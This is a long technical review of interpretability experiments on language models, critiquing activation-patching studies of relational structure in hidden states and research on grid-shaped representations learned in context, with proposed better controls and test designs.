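Kobrosly predicts that for relations with r arguments, D will be largest at k = r, because tuples with smaller k contain only some of the arguments. This prediction has a built-in advantage, because r is also the largest k tested. The advantage remains when Kobrosly adds the predicate (here, "gives") to each tuple, because the expected peak and the largest k both move to r + 1.

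A peak at k = r could also arise from pooling. Suppose that giver and gift always give a positive sign, and gift and receiver always a negative one. Each kind of pair is consistent, but computing a single entropy over both makes the signs look random, so D is low at k = 2. At k = r there is only one choice of roles, so nothing is pooled. Computing the entropy separately for each choice of roles would remove this problem.

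### What the diagnostic found

Kobrosly chose the best layer on half the prompts and measured D on the other half, with 50 prompts for each number of arguments.

| Model | 3 arguments | 4 arguments | 5 arguments | 6 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.821 | 0.959 |
| 70B | 0.309 | 0.474 | 0.653 | 0.425 |
| 405B | 0.095 | 0.226 | 0.610 | 0.389 |

All twelve values are clearly above zero, so the hidden states distinguish arguments of the same relation from arguments of different relations. Mixed tuples keep the same roles in the same order, so the difference cannot come from role alone. It could still come from position in the text, since the arguments of one relation usually appear close together.

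With several new prompt templates, D was higher at the expected k than at any smaller k in 22 of 24 cases. The 8B and 70B models each had one exception, and one of the 70B model's positive margins was only 0.001.

The signal gets weaker as the models get larger, although the larger models are more capable. It also comes from different prompts and layers than the grid experiment. In the two larger models, Kobrosly computed the diagnostic at layer 20 and later but patched the grid at layer 5. The grid experiment therefore has to be judged without support from the diagnostic.

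### The grid experiment

Each prompt describes a grid with rows A00 to A07 and columns B00 to B07. It lists the rows in order, with a YES or NO for every column. In the clean version, each row maps to the column with the same number, so the YESes lie on the diagonal. In the corrupt version, some rows map to a column that another row already uses. The model has to choose the description that fits the YESes from options that include the clean map, the corrupt map, a grid of only NOs and a grid of only YESes.

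The 405B model answered every prompt correctly. The 70B model got all the clean prompts and 87.5% of the corrupt ones right. The 8B model scored 25% on both, the score expected from random guessing among four options.

Kobrosly ran the corrupt prompt, changed the hidden states at the markers at layer 5, and let the model continue. Let g be the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupt answer. Recovery is then

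R = (g_patched − g_corrupt) / (g_clean − g_corrupt).

If g is 9 on the clean prompt and −7 on the corrupt one, a patch that brings it to 1 has a recovery of 8/16, or 0.5. For the 8B model, the two answers' logits differed by only 0.029 on average, so small changes produce large, meaningless ratios. Restoring the configuration gave a recovery of 0.531, and adding noise gave −0.339. Kobrosly does not use this model as evidence.

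The table gives average recovery over 32 prompts for the other two. Its last column shows the grid that the markers would form if each hidden state at layer 5 still mainly encoded its own word.

| State of the markers after the patch | 70B | 405B | Grid they would spell out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean states | 1.006 | 0.996 | clean |
| Clean configuration, corrupt centroid | 1.006 | 0.995 | clean |
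| Corrupt configuration, clean centroid | 0.002 | 0.003 | corrupt |
| Corrupt states plus noise as large as the full change | 0.024 | 0.023 | corrupt |
| Corrupt configuration, randomly rotated | 0.478 | 0.603 | none |
| Clean configuration, shuffled among the markers | 0.140 | 0.093 | a different wrong grid |
| Clean configuration, reflected along one axis | 0.004 | 0.005 | unclear |
| Clean configuration from another prompt | 1.009 | 0.992 | clean |
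| Corrupt configuration from another prompt | 0.024 | −0.001 | another corrupt grid |
| Corrupt states, with the clean change added at other tokens | −0.096 | −0.040 | corrupt |

The last five rows come from a separate run, in which the clean configuration with the corrupt centroid scored 1.006 and 0.991.

Kobrosly concludes that the model's answer depends on the ordered shape of the markers' hidden states, rather than on their mean or the size of the change. The results fit this conclusion, but they also fit a simpler one, that the model gives the clean answer when the patched markers spell out the clean grid.

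### How far could the centroid move?

The centroid control is informative only if the clean and corrupt centroids differ. Take the toy states from before, (1, 0) for YES and (0, 1) for NO. Suppose that among n markers, u change from NO to YES and w change from YES to NO. The mean shift is m = ((u − w)/n)(1, −1), so n‖m‖² is 2(u − w)²/n. The squared size of the whole change is 2(u + w). The share that belongs to the mean shift is therefore

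(u − w)² / (n(u + w)).

Kobrosly's corrupt map still gives each row one target, so both grids have 8 YESes and 56 NOs. Every row that changes loses one YES and gains another, so u equals w and the share is zero.

Real clean and corrupt centroids will not match exactly. Kobrosly's steering tables list the recovery for each method but not the length of the mean shift, so they don't show how far the centroid moved. Recovery is almost the same with the clean states as with the clean configuration and the corrupt centroid, which is consistent with the two centroids nearly coinciding. But it would also be almost the same if the mean shift were large and had little effect on the output, so counting the YESes is a stronger argument that the centroids are close.

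If the mean shift is close to zero, the centroid patch leaves the corrupt run almost unchanged, and a recovery of 0.002 is unsurprising. Kobrosly also tried a shift of about the same length in a random direction and got recoveries of 0.001 and 0.003. This control doesn't help, because a tiny shift should have little effect in any direction.

It is easy to accidentally build a control that cannot have any effect. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) patched the instruction word that determines the answer. As a control, they patched words from the text before the instruction, and the answer never changed. But that text is the same in both prompts, and attention runs only backward, so the patch replaced each hidden state with an identical one.

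The failed centroid patch rules out the possibility that the model had already computed by layer 5 that the map was one-to-one and stored this conclusion at every marker. In that case, the centroids would have differed, and moving them might have changed the answer. This was always unlikely so early in the network, and the first rows' markers cannot contain a conclusion about the whole grid because they come before the rest of it.

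### Words or relations?

At the input layer, patching the markers would be the same as typing the clean grid. The 70B model has 80 layers and the 405B model has 126, so layer 5 is still close to the input.

Pola and Balasubramanian's main experiment shows what to expect from a patch this early. One of their prompts lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", followed by a question about the value of one field. They replaced the hidden state of "glyph" in the question with that of "fruit" from a second prompt, one layer at a time, in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The patch often changed the answer from the earliest layers up to a certain layer, but rarely did after it. In the 8B model, patching the last token instead had almost no effect before that layer and more effect after it, though never as much as patching the word had earlier.

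They also tried tasks with two steps, such as finding a value and then giving its first letter. The drop came at about the same layer as in the one-step tasks. Patching the changed word therefore seems to show up to which layer the model depends on reading that word, but not how it computes the answer from it. Their models are smaller than the ones Kobrosly steered, and they changed one word rather than several markers, so the exact layer does not carry over.

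Other evidence also places the use of relations in later layers. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) reports that in 16 language models, early layers encode a table broadly and middle layers pick out the cells relevant to the question. In the stories about drinks, Prakash and colleagues had to patch layers 33–38 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to swap the drinks' marks. They also studied Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the larger of the two models that Kobrosly steered.

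Prakash and colleagues left the words unchanged, so their patch could not have worked by restoring a word. Kobrosly replaced the state of a NO with the state of a YES. The pattern of YESes is a configuration, but it exists in the text before the model computes anything.

Kobrosly also measured whether the patch restored geometry deeper in the network, using the planes spanned by the hidden states of a row label and a column label at layer 35 for each changed row. Restoring the configuration brought this measure most of the way back to its clean value, with recoveries of 0.895 in the 70B model and 0.881 in the 405B model. Because a model that has clean markers at layer 5 will go on to compute nearly clean states at layer 35, this result is not independent support for a relation at layer 5. The recovery may fall short of 1 because other tokens had already attended to the corrupt markers in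 the first five layers.

It is also unclear how much this geometry reveals about the relation. In the grid, the label A03 comes before all the markers in its row, and each column label comes before its own marker, so neither label can encode whether A03 points to that column. If the measure uses these labels, rather than later mentions of them, it can only reflect earlier markers.

The geometric measures also varied between runs. In the 70B model, the same configuration patch, with the same number of prompts and the same layers, gave a recovery of 0.895 in the main run and 0.719 in the separate run. A second measure, based on determinant signs among the markers, went from 0.560 to 1.348. Recovery of the answer was 1.006 in both runs and is the more dependable result.

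### Many paths to the same states

Kobrosly moved the markers toward their clean states in steps of 5%. Some methods move them in a straight line, and others rotate them into place or replace a few at a time. Ten of the 19 methods target the clean configuration, and their final recoveries range from 1.004 to 1.006 in the 70B model and from 0.994 to 0.996 in the 405B model.

Several of these paths end at exactly the same hidden states, so their agreement is not independent replication. Two of the ten are the same path under different names, as Kobrosly points out. The straight path and the one that replaces a few markers at a time also end at the same states, once every marker has its clean state. The model's output then depends only on those states, so the answers must match. Methods that keep the corrupt centroid end at states that differ from these only by the small mean shift.

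The 8B model illustrates this because its small logit gap magnifies any difference. Recovery ends at 0.335 on both the straight path and the path that replaces a few markers at a time, but at 0.531 when only the configuration is restored.

The paths do differ between their endpoints. Kobrosly multiplied the recovery of the answer by the recovery of the geometry at each step and computed the area under the resulting curve. If both rose evenly from 0 to 1, the area would be one third. In the 70B model, the area was 0.378 for the straight path and 0.211 for replacing a few markers at a time. In the 405B model, the areas were 0.365 and 0.181.

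Kobrosly takes this as evidence that smooth movement of the whole configuration captures the intervention better than a count of corrected markers. But if only five of eight rows point to the right column, the clean description is still false, and a model that reads the grid well should treat it as false until the last row is fixed. The lower score may therefore reflect correct reading. The halfway states on the straight path, by contrast, are mixtures of YES and NO that no real grid produces.

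### What the failed controls have in common

Three of the failed controls leave the corrupt grid readable. Moving the centroid hardly changes the markers, adding noise does not remove the original states, and adding the clean change at other tokens does not touch the markers. So on almost any account, the model should keep giving the corrupt answer.

Shuffling the clean states among the markers is a more demanding control, but it also moves the YESes to other cells. If the shuffle includes all 64 markers, the chance that the YESes form any one-to-one map is about 1 in 110,000, and the chance that all eight return to the diagonal is far smaller. The low recovery confirms that which cells contain a YES matters, but any model that solves the task must be sensitive to that.

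Kobrosly's corrupt maps vary between prompts, so patching in the corrupt configuration from another prompt often replaces one wrong map with a different one. If the model compared the grid with the exact map described in the corrupt answer, a different map should weaken its preference for that answer. Yet recovery was near zero, at 0.024 in the 70B model and −0.001 in the 405B model. The corrupt maps may resemble one another too closely for the difference to matter, or the model may only check whether the YESes lie on the diagonal and choose the corrupt answer if they do not.

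A diagonal check would also explain the low recovery after shuffling. It might explain the otherwise odd result for the reflected configuration, where the model preferred the corrupt answer as strongly as before even though reflection replaces the corrupt pattern. The model could check the diagonal in every prompt, because the clean map is always the identity, and it would then not need to represent which column each row points to.

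Random rotation is the only control with a substantial recovery, and damage to the markers could explain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a difference between two logits can increase because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. Suppose g is 9 on the clean prompt and −9 on the corrupt one, and a patch makes the markers unreadable. If the model then prefers neither map, g is 0 and recovery is 0.5. The observed recoveries were 0.478 (95% confidence interval 0.361–0.589) and 0.603 (0.480–0.711).

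The other two options gained almost no probability, so the damage did not make the model choose at random among all four. It may still have been choosing at random between the two maps. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at each answer's logit separately, which would show whether the clean answer's logit rose or the corrupt answer's fell.

The transfer from another prompt succeeded, but every clean prompt has the same map, so the donor's markers describe the grid that the recipient should have had. The result shows that the hidden states at the markers do not have to match the rest of the prompt closely, and that one fixed set of states could probably work for all prompts. It does not show transfer between different maps, as Kobrosly acknowledges.

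### A test that separates number from placement

The grid experiment shows that the markers at layer 5 are enough to determine the answer. The model gave the clean answer despite any information the other tokens had already received from the corrupt markers. The experiment also shows that a vector shared by all the markers cannot replace information about which markers are YES. Testing whether the model uses some information from the centroid and some from the configuration would require varying the number of YESes and their placement separately.

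Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching only finds information that differs between the clean and corrupt prompts. They recommend several kinds of corrupt prompt, each changing a different property. For the 8-by-8 grid, four versions are enough:

| Grid | YESes in the left half | YESes in the right half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, left | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Few, right | 0 | 16 | 16 |
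| Many, left | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Many, right | 16 | 32 | 48 |

The model would answer two questions about each grid: whether it has more YESes or more NOs, and which half has more YESes. The first answer depends only on how many YESes and NOs there are, and the second only on where they are placed.

Changing "few, left" into "few, right" alters 32 markers, 16 from YES to NO and 16 from NO to YES, so the mean shift is zero in the toy model. Changing "few, left" into "many, right" can also alter 32 markers, all from NO to YES, if the 16 YESes in the left half stay where they are. By the formula above, half of the squared size of this change is mean shift and half is configuration.

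In this second case, the mean shift moves every marker halfway from NO toward YES. The remainders then move the right half of the markers the rest of the way to YES and the left half back to NO. If the model reads the number from the centroid, the mean shift alone should change the answer to the first question but not the second, and the remainders alone should change the answer to the second. Both patches make large changes to the markers, so neither is trivial.

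A successful mean shift on the number question would show that the centroid patch can work on this kind of prompt, which Kobrosly's experiment cannot show. Its failure on the placement question would then be informative. Failure on both questions would be harder to interpret, since a state halfway between YES and NO may not work like either word. Trying several strengths of the shift would help, as would patching in the opposite direction. Kobrosly always started from the corrupt prompt, which tests whether the clean states are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that inserting corrupt states into the clean run tests whether the clean states are necessary, and that the two tests can give different results.

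This design would still not separate a relation from the words that express it. To do that, researchers would have to repeat the patch at every layer, as Pola and Balasubramanian did, and look for the layer where restoring the markers stops working. They could then patch tokens that are the same in both prompts. The semicolon at the end of each row is a good candidate because it comes after all the row's markers and can carry information from them. If patching the semicolons in the middle layers changes the answer, the model has moved information about the grid away from the words YES and NO.

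The clean map should vary too, as Kobrosly also suggests. There are 40,320 ways to match eight rows with eight columns one-to-one, so researchers could use a new map in every prompt. They could then ask a question that a model could not answer by checking the diagonal, such as which column A03 points to.

Researchers could then swap the hidden states of the semicolons that end rows A03 and A05. The swap leaves the centroid unchanged, inserts no new words and uses only states the model itself produced. If the model finds a row's column by going to the semicolon in the right place, its answers for the two rows should swap. If each semicolon's state also carries a mark of its row, and keeps that mark when moved, as the countries in Feng and Steinhardt's texts did, the answers may stay the same. Researchers would then have to estimate the rows' marks and swap only those.

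## Does a visible arrangement of tokens mean that the model uses it?

Hidden states sometimes form an arrangement that matches a structure in the text. In an early example, *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) trained a matrix B so that ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖², a squared distance between the hidden states of two words, matched the number of steps between those words in the sentence's syntax tree. The distances were accurate enough to reconstruct much of the tree from the states of BERT and an older model, ELMo. Adding the same vector to every hidden state would not change these distances, so the probe depends only on the configuration.

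The fit did not show that the models use the tree. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested this in *What if This Modified That?* They changed the hidden states of ambiguous sentences until a probe decoded a different tree from them, then ran the remaining layers on the changed states. The predictions of some BERT-based models shifted toward ones consistent with the new tree.

### A grid in the hidden states

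Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "milk" and "opera", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They generated a text by repeatedly moving to a random horizontal or vertical neighbor and writing down its word. The model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, saw only the resulting sequence of words. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to neighbors of the current word. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score 19%, because a word has three neighbors on average.

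To look for the grid, Park and colleagues took the hidden states of the last 50 tokens at a late layer and averaged them by word. They then applied principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean of the 16 averages and finds the directions in which they vary most. Plotted along the first two directions, the words formed no pattern early in the walk, but after enough text they formed a slightly distorted copy of the grid. The plot shows how the 16 averages are arranged, not the individual tokens, and it cannot show a shift that all the words share, because subtracting the mean removes it.

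They measured the match with Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbors have similar states. It is also zero if all words have the same state, so they repeated the analysis with standardized states and got similar but noisier results. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

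They also argued that copying from the text could not explain the accuracy. Their model of copying gives a correct answer if a word has appeared at least once before or, in a second version, at least twice. With 25 words, the two versions predict 98% and 91% accuracy after 100 tokens, and Llama improved more slowly than either. But this rules out only a perfect memory that needs to see a word once or twice. A mechanism that needs to see each transition more often, or that recalls it imperfectly, would also improve more slowly.

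Another of their experiments shows that a model's predictions need not follow the most visible arrangement. They put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But with enough text, the model predicted neighbors on the new ring.

### How copying could draw the map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) attributes both the model's predictions and the visible arrangement of tokens to two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next. Induction heads use this information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If "apple bird" appeared before, they raise the probability of "bird" after the next "apple". Consecutive words in the walk are always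 neighbors, so a word that followed the current one before is always a valid next word.

Previous-token heads also mix each word's state with a neighbor's. A word's state, averaged over many occurrences, then contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbors. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors, adding to each the average of its neighbors' vectors. The vectors showed no pattern at first, but after this single step their first two components formed a clear grid.

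A 2-by-2 grid shows why this works. Put A and D at opposite corners, and B and C at the other two. After mixing, the vectors are

A′ = A + (B + C)/2, D′ = D + (B + C)/2,
B′ = B + (A + D)/2, C′ = C + (A + D)/2.

Both A′ + D′ and B′ + C′ equal A + B + C + D. The two diagonals therefore have the same midpoint, so the four points form a parallelogram with every word at the correct corner, whatever the original vectors were.

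On larger grids, mixing strengthens patterns that change gradually from one neighbor to the next and weakens those that alternate. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, proved for a simplified transformer that repeating this over many layers leaves mainly the smoothest patterns. The smoothest is a constant shared by every word, which principal component analysis removes. The next two serve as the coordinates of the map. The proof assumes that attention is a mixture of attention to the same word, its neighbors, all words and the first token. In Llama, these four types accounted for over 70% of attention connections. The theory explains how the map can arise, but does not establish whether later layers use it.

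Arditi also plotted individual tokens and found that when "math" followed "plane", its state tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane". The neat grid therefore appears only after averaging over different preceding tokens.

Previous-token mixing does not explain why the map takes so long to appear, as Arditi acknowledges. Each of the 16 words occurs about three times in a 50-token window, whether the window comes early or late, so mixing should produce a similar picture at both stages. Attention to many earlier neighbors, as in the model of Yang and colleagues, could explain the delay.

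### Removing heads and removing directions

To test the role of these heads, Arditi set the outputs of some of Llama's 1,024 attention heads to zero:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | clear |
| 32 chosen at random from the rest | about 85% | – |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 60% | – |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% | clear |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 60% | – |
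| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% | disrupted |

The fourth row shows that the model can keep a clear map and still predict badly, so the map is not sufficient for accurate prediction, but it could still be necessary. To show that the model doesn't need the map, an experiment would have to destroy it and leave accuracy intact, and none of these did. Removing previous-token heads damages both the map and accuracy, but this doesn't settle whether the model uses the map, because induction heads also depend on those heads.

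Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the map's directions instead. Ransome found the first two components in ten walks over the same grid and combined them into a three-dimensional subspace. Deleting this subspace lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace gave 89.7%. Removing 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and also removing the subspace lowered it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help.

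The deletion shows that the model uses something in the subspace. However, the 16 words differ most along these directions, so the deletion also removes information about which word is which. The model would need that information to copy words just as much as to use a map. A random subspace is a weak control because the words hardly differ along it. A better control would delete three directions along which the words differ just as much but do not form a grid.

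Ransome also found that when the same words were in different places, the map lay in a nearly unrelated subspace. Neighbor mixing predicts this, because it makes the left-to-right direction from the vectors of the particular words on each side. This result makes it harder to see how later layers would use the map. A later layer has fixed weights, so it could not read a word's column from one fixed direction in every text and would have to compare tokens with one another. By contrast, the directions of the item and relation indices that Dai and colleagues found stay the same when the words change within one kind of story.

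### Moving the current word

Park and colleagues ran a small causal test. They replaced the last token's coordinates along the first two components with the average coordinates of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 68% when they replaced three components and 17% without an intervention.

The last token's place on the map thus affects the prediction. But every word has its own place there, so moving the state to the place of "milk" may only make later layers treat the current word as "milk". Induction heads could then predict the words that followed "milk" earlier. If the intervention is late in the network, induction heads may not be needed, because the average state for "milk" already contains the model's predictions about what comes next.

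Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gradually moved the last token's state from one word to another on a 5-by-5 grid of words. When they moved it in a straight line, as adding more and more of a difference-of-means vector does, the predictions jumped between distant places on the grid. They then fitted a curved surface through the average states of all 25 words. As the state moved along this surface, the predictions passed through the places in between.

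The surface therefore gives better control than a straight line. This does not show that the model uses the map, because the surface was built to pass through the average state of every word. If each of those states makes the model predict what follows the corresponding word, the predictions will change in order even if the model only copies. Each intervention also changed only one token, so neither tested whether the model compares the positions of several words.

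### Transitions that never appeared

A map would let a model predict transitions it has not seen. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested this with a walk on a 4-by-4 grid that had four words at each place. Each time the walk reached a place, one of its words appeared at random. They withheld transitions between certain words of neighboring places until the end. Gemma-2-27B still gave words from neighboring places higher logits than other words.

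A model cannot produce this result by copying exact pairs of words, but it can by copying what followed similar words. The four words at each place were similar in meaning, such as four foods or four animals. If animal words have followed some food words, an attention head that matches similar words could predict an animal after another food without representing where either group lies on the grid. Giving each place four unrelated words would make this much harder.

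Hosseini and colleagues also found that the path from one token's hidden state to the next became straighter as the text grew, and that this straightening tracked the logits of valid neighbors. They did not intervene on the path, so we don't know whether the model uses this pattern either.

### Asking a new question about the map

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply the map to a different task. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2 with 13 billion, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They measured the map by its Dirichlet energy and by the correlation between distances in the hidden states and distances on the grid or line.

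In the first experiment, the models had to give the next word either directly after the walk or in a separate reply. The map was about equally clear in both cases, but the models reliably gave a valid word directly after the walk and struggled in the reply. We would expect this difference if the models were copying. Directly after the walk, the current token is the last word, which induction heads can match to earlier occurrences. In the reply, formatting tokens come in between, so the model must first find the last word again.

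After the walk, the second experiment added examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two places below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Words two places apart never follow each other in the walk, so recalling one transition is not enough.

All four models did poorly overall. Their best results on this rule, about 40%, came on the 4-by-4 grid, and a model might reach that score without using a map. Only eight words on that grid have another word two places below them, and six of these pairs served as examples, which used up 12 of the 16 words. Apart from the word in the question, three unused words remained, so a model that guessed among them would be right 33% of the time.

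The models did much better when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, with some scoring above 75% on the smaller grid. They could therefore often infer the rule but had trouble working out the map from the walk, and longer walks did not help.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned representations are largely "inert", meaning present but not used for the new task. But they also found that the map was weaker in the hidden states of the example words than in those of the same words during the walk. The models may have failed to carry the map to the tokens where the task required it, rather than failing to use a map that was already there.

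Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini 2.5 models tested with stated coordinates solved the task almost perfectly. Other structures learned from a prompt may be easier to use. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models use a structured subspace when they infer concepts from descriptions and a few examples.

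### Two graphs and one vector

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate together. They gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a 4-by-4 grid and on a ring of 16 words. In one experiment, the two graphs used the same words in different arrangements, and the text switched between them in segments of 100 tokens. They report that when each graph made up half of the text, the averaged hidden states held both graphs in perpendicular subspaces, whereas they expected copying to produce a single blend.

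However, principal components are always perpendicular, so two graphs that appear in different components will be perpendicular too. Neighbor mixing could also leave traces of both graphs, because a word's average state would include its neighbors from each one.

Their numerical measure does not show the map getting clearer either. It divides the Dirichlet energy by the overall spread of the states, so lower values mean a better match. As the ring became visible in the plots, the value rose from 0.785 to 0.828. By their formula, unrelated vectors on a ring of 16 words would score about 1.07, and one full round of neighbor mixing would lower this to 0.4.

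They also found that the model needs more text to learn the grid than the ring, and they interpret this as a bias toward simpler structures, which copying would not have. But the grid has 48 possible transitions and the ring has 32. A walk of 960 steps includes each grid transition about 20 times and each ring transition about 30 times, so a model that copies should also learn the ring faster.

For their causal tests, Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired a grid walk with a ring walk that ended at the same word. Their score was the average logit of that word's grid neighbors minus that of its ring neighbors. Patching the last token's hidden state from the grid prompt into the ring prompt gave a recovery of 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The model has only 32 layers, so high recovery at layer 30 is expected.

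At layers 26 and 30, the patch also favored grid neighbors that never appeared next to the current word in the ring prompt. This does not rule out copying, because the patched state came from the grid prompt, where those transitions could have appeared.

They then tried a single difference-of-means vector, the average last-token state after grid walks minus the average after ring walks. Adding this vector at its original length to the last token of new ring prompts gave a recovery of 0.09. At five times that length, recovery was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for a random vector of the same length and −0.01 for a vector computed from shuffled labels. Subtracting the vector strengthened the preference for the ring.

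This suggests how the two ways of carrying information could work together. The arrangement of many tokens would record the neighbors in each graph, and a shift at the last token would select which graph applies. The experiment does not establish this selection, because the steered prompts contained only ring walks, so there was no grid to select. Also, a single vector used for every current word cannot specify each word's grid neighbors. Consistent with this, Kowalyshyn and colleagues found it hard to raise the logits of neighbors that the prompt had not shown.

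A recovery of 0.45 can occur without the model switching to the grid. As with Kobrosly's randomly rotated markers, the intervention may only have removed the model's original preference, which here was for the ring.

A mixed text would allow a direct test, because it would show the model both graphs. Researchers could add the vector at the last token and check, for each of the 16 words, whether that word's own grid neighbors become more probable. If they do, the neighbors must come from what the model stored about the text, and the vector only selects the graph. The model might still be copying from the grid segments. A test for a map would have to require a relation that no single transition shows, such as which word lies two places below the current one.
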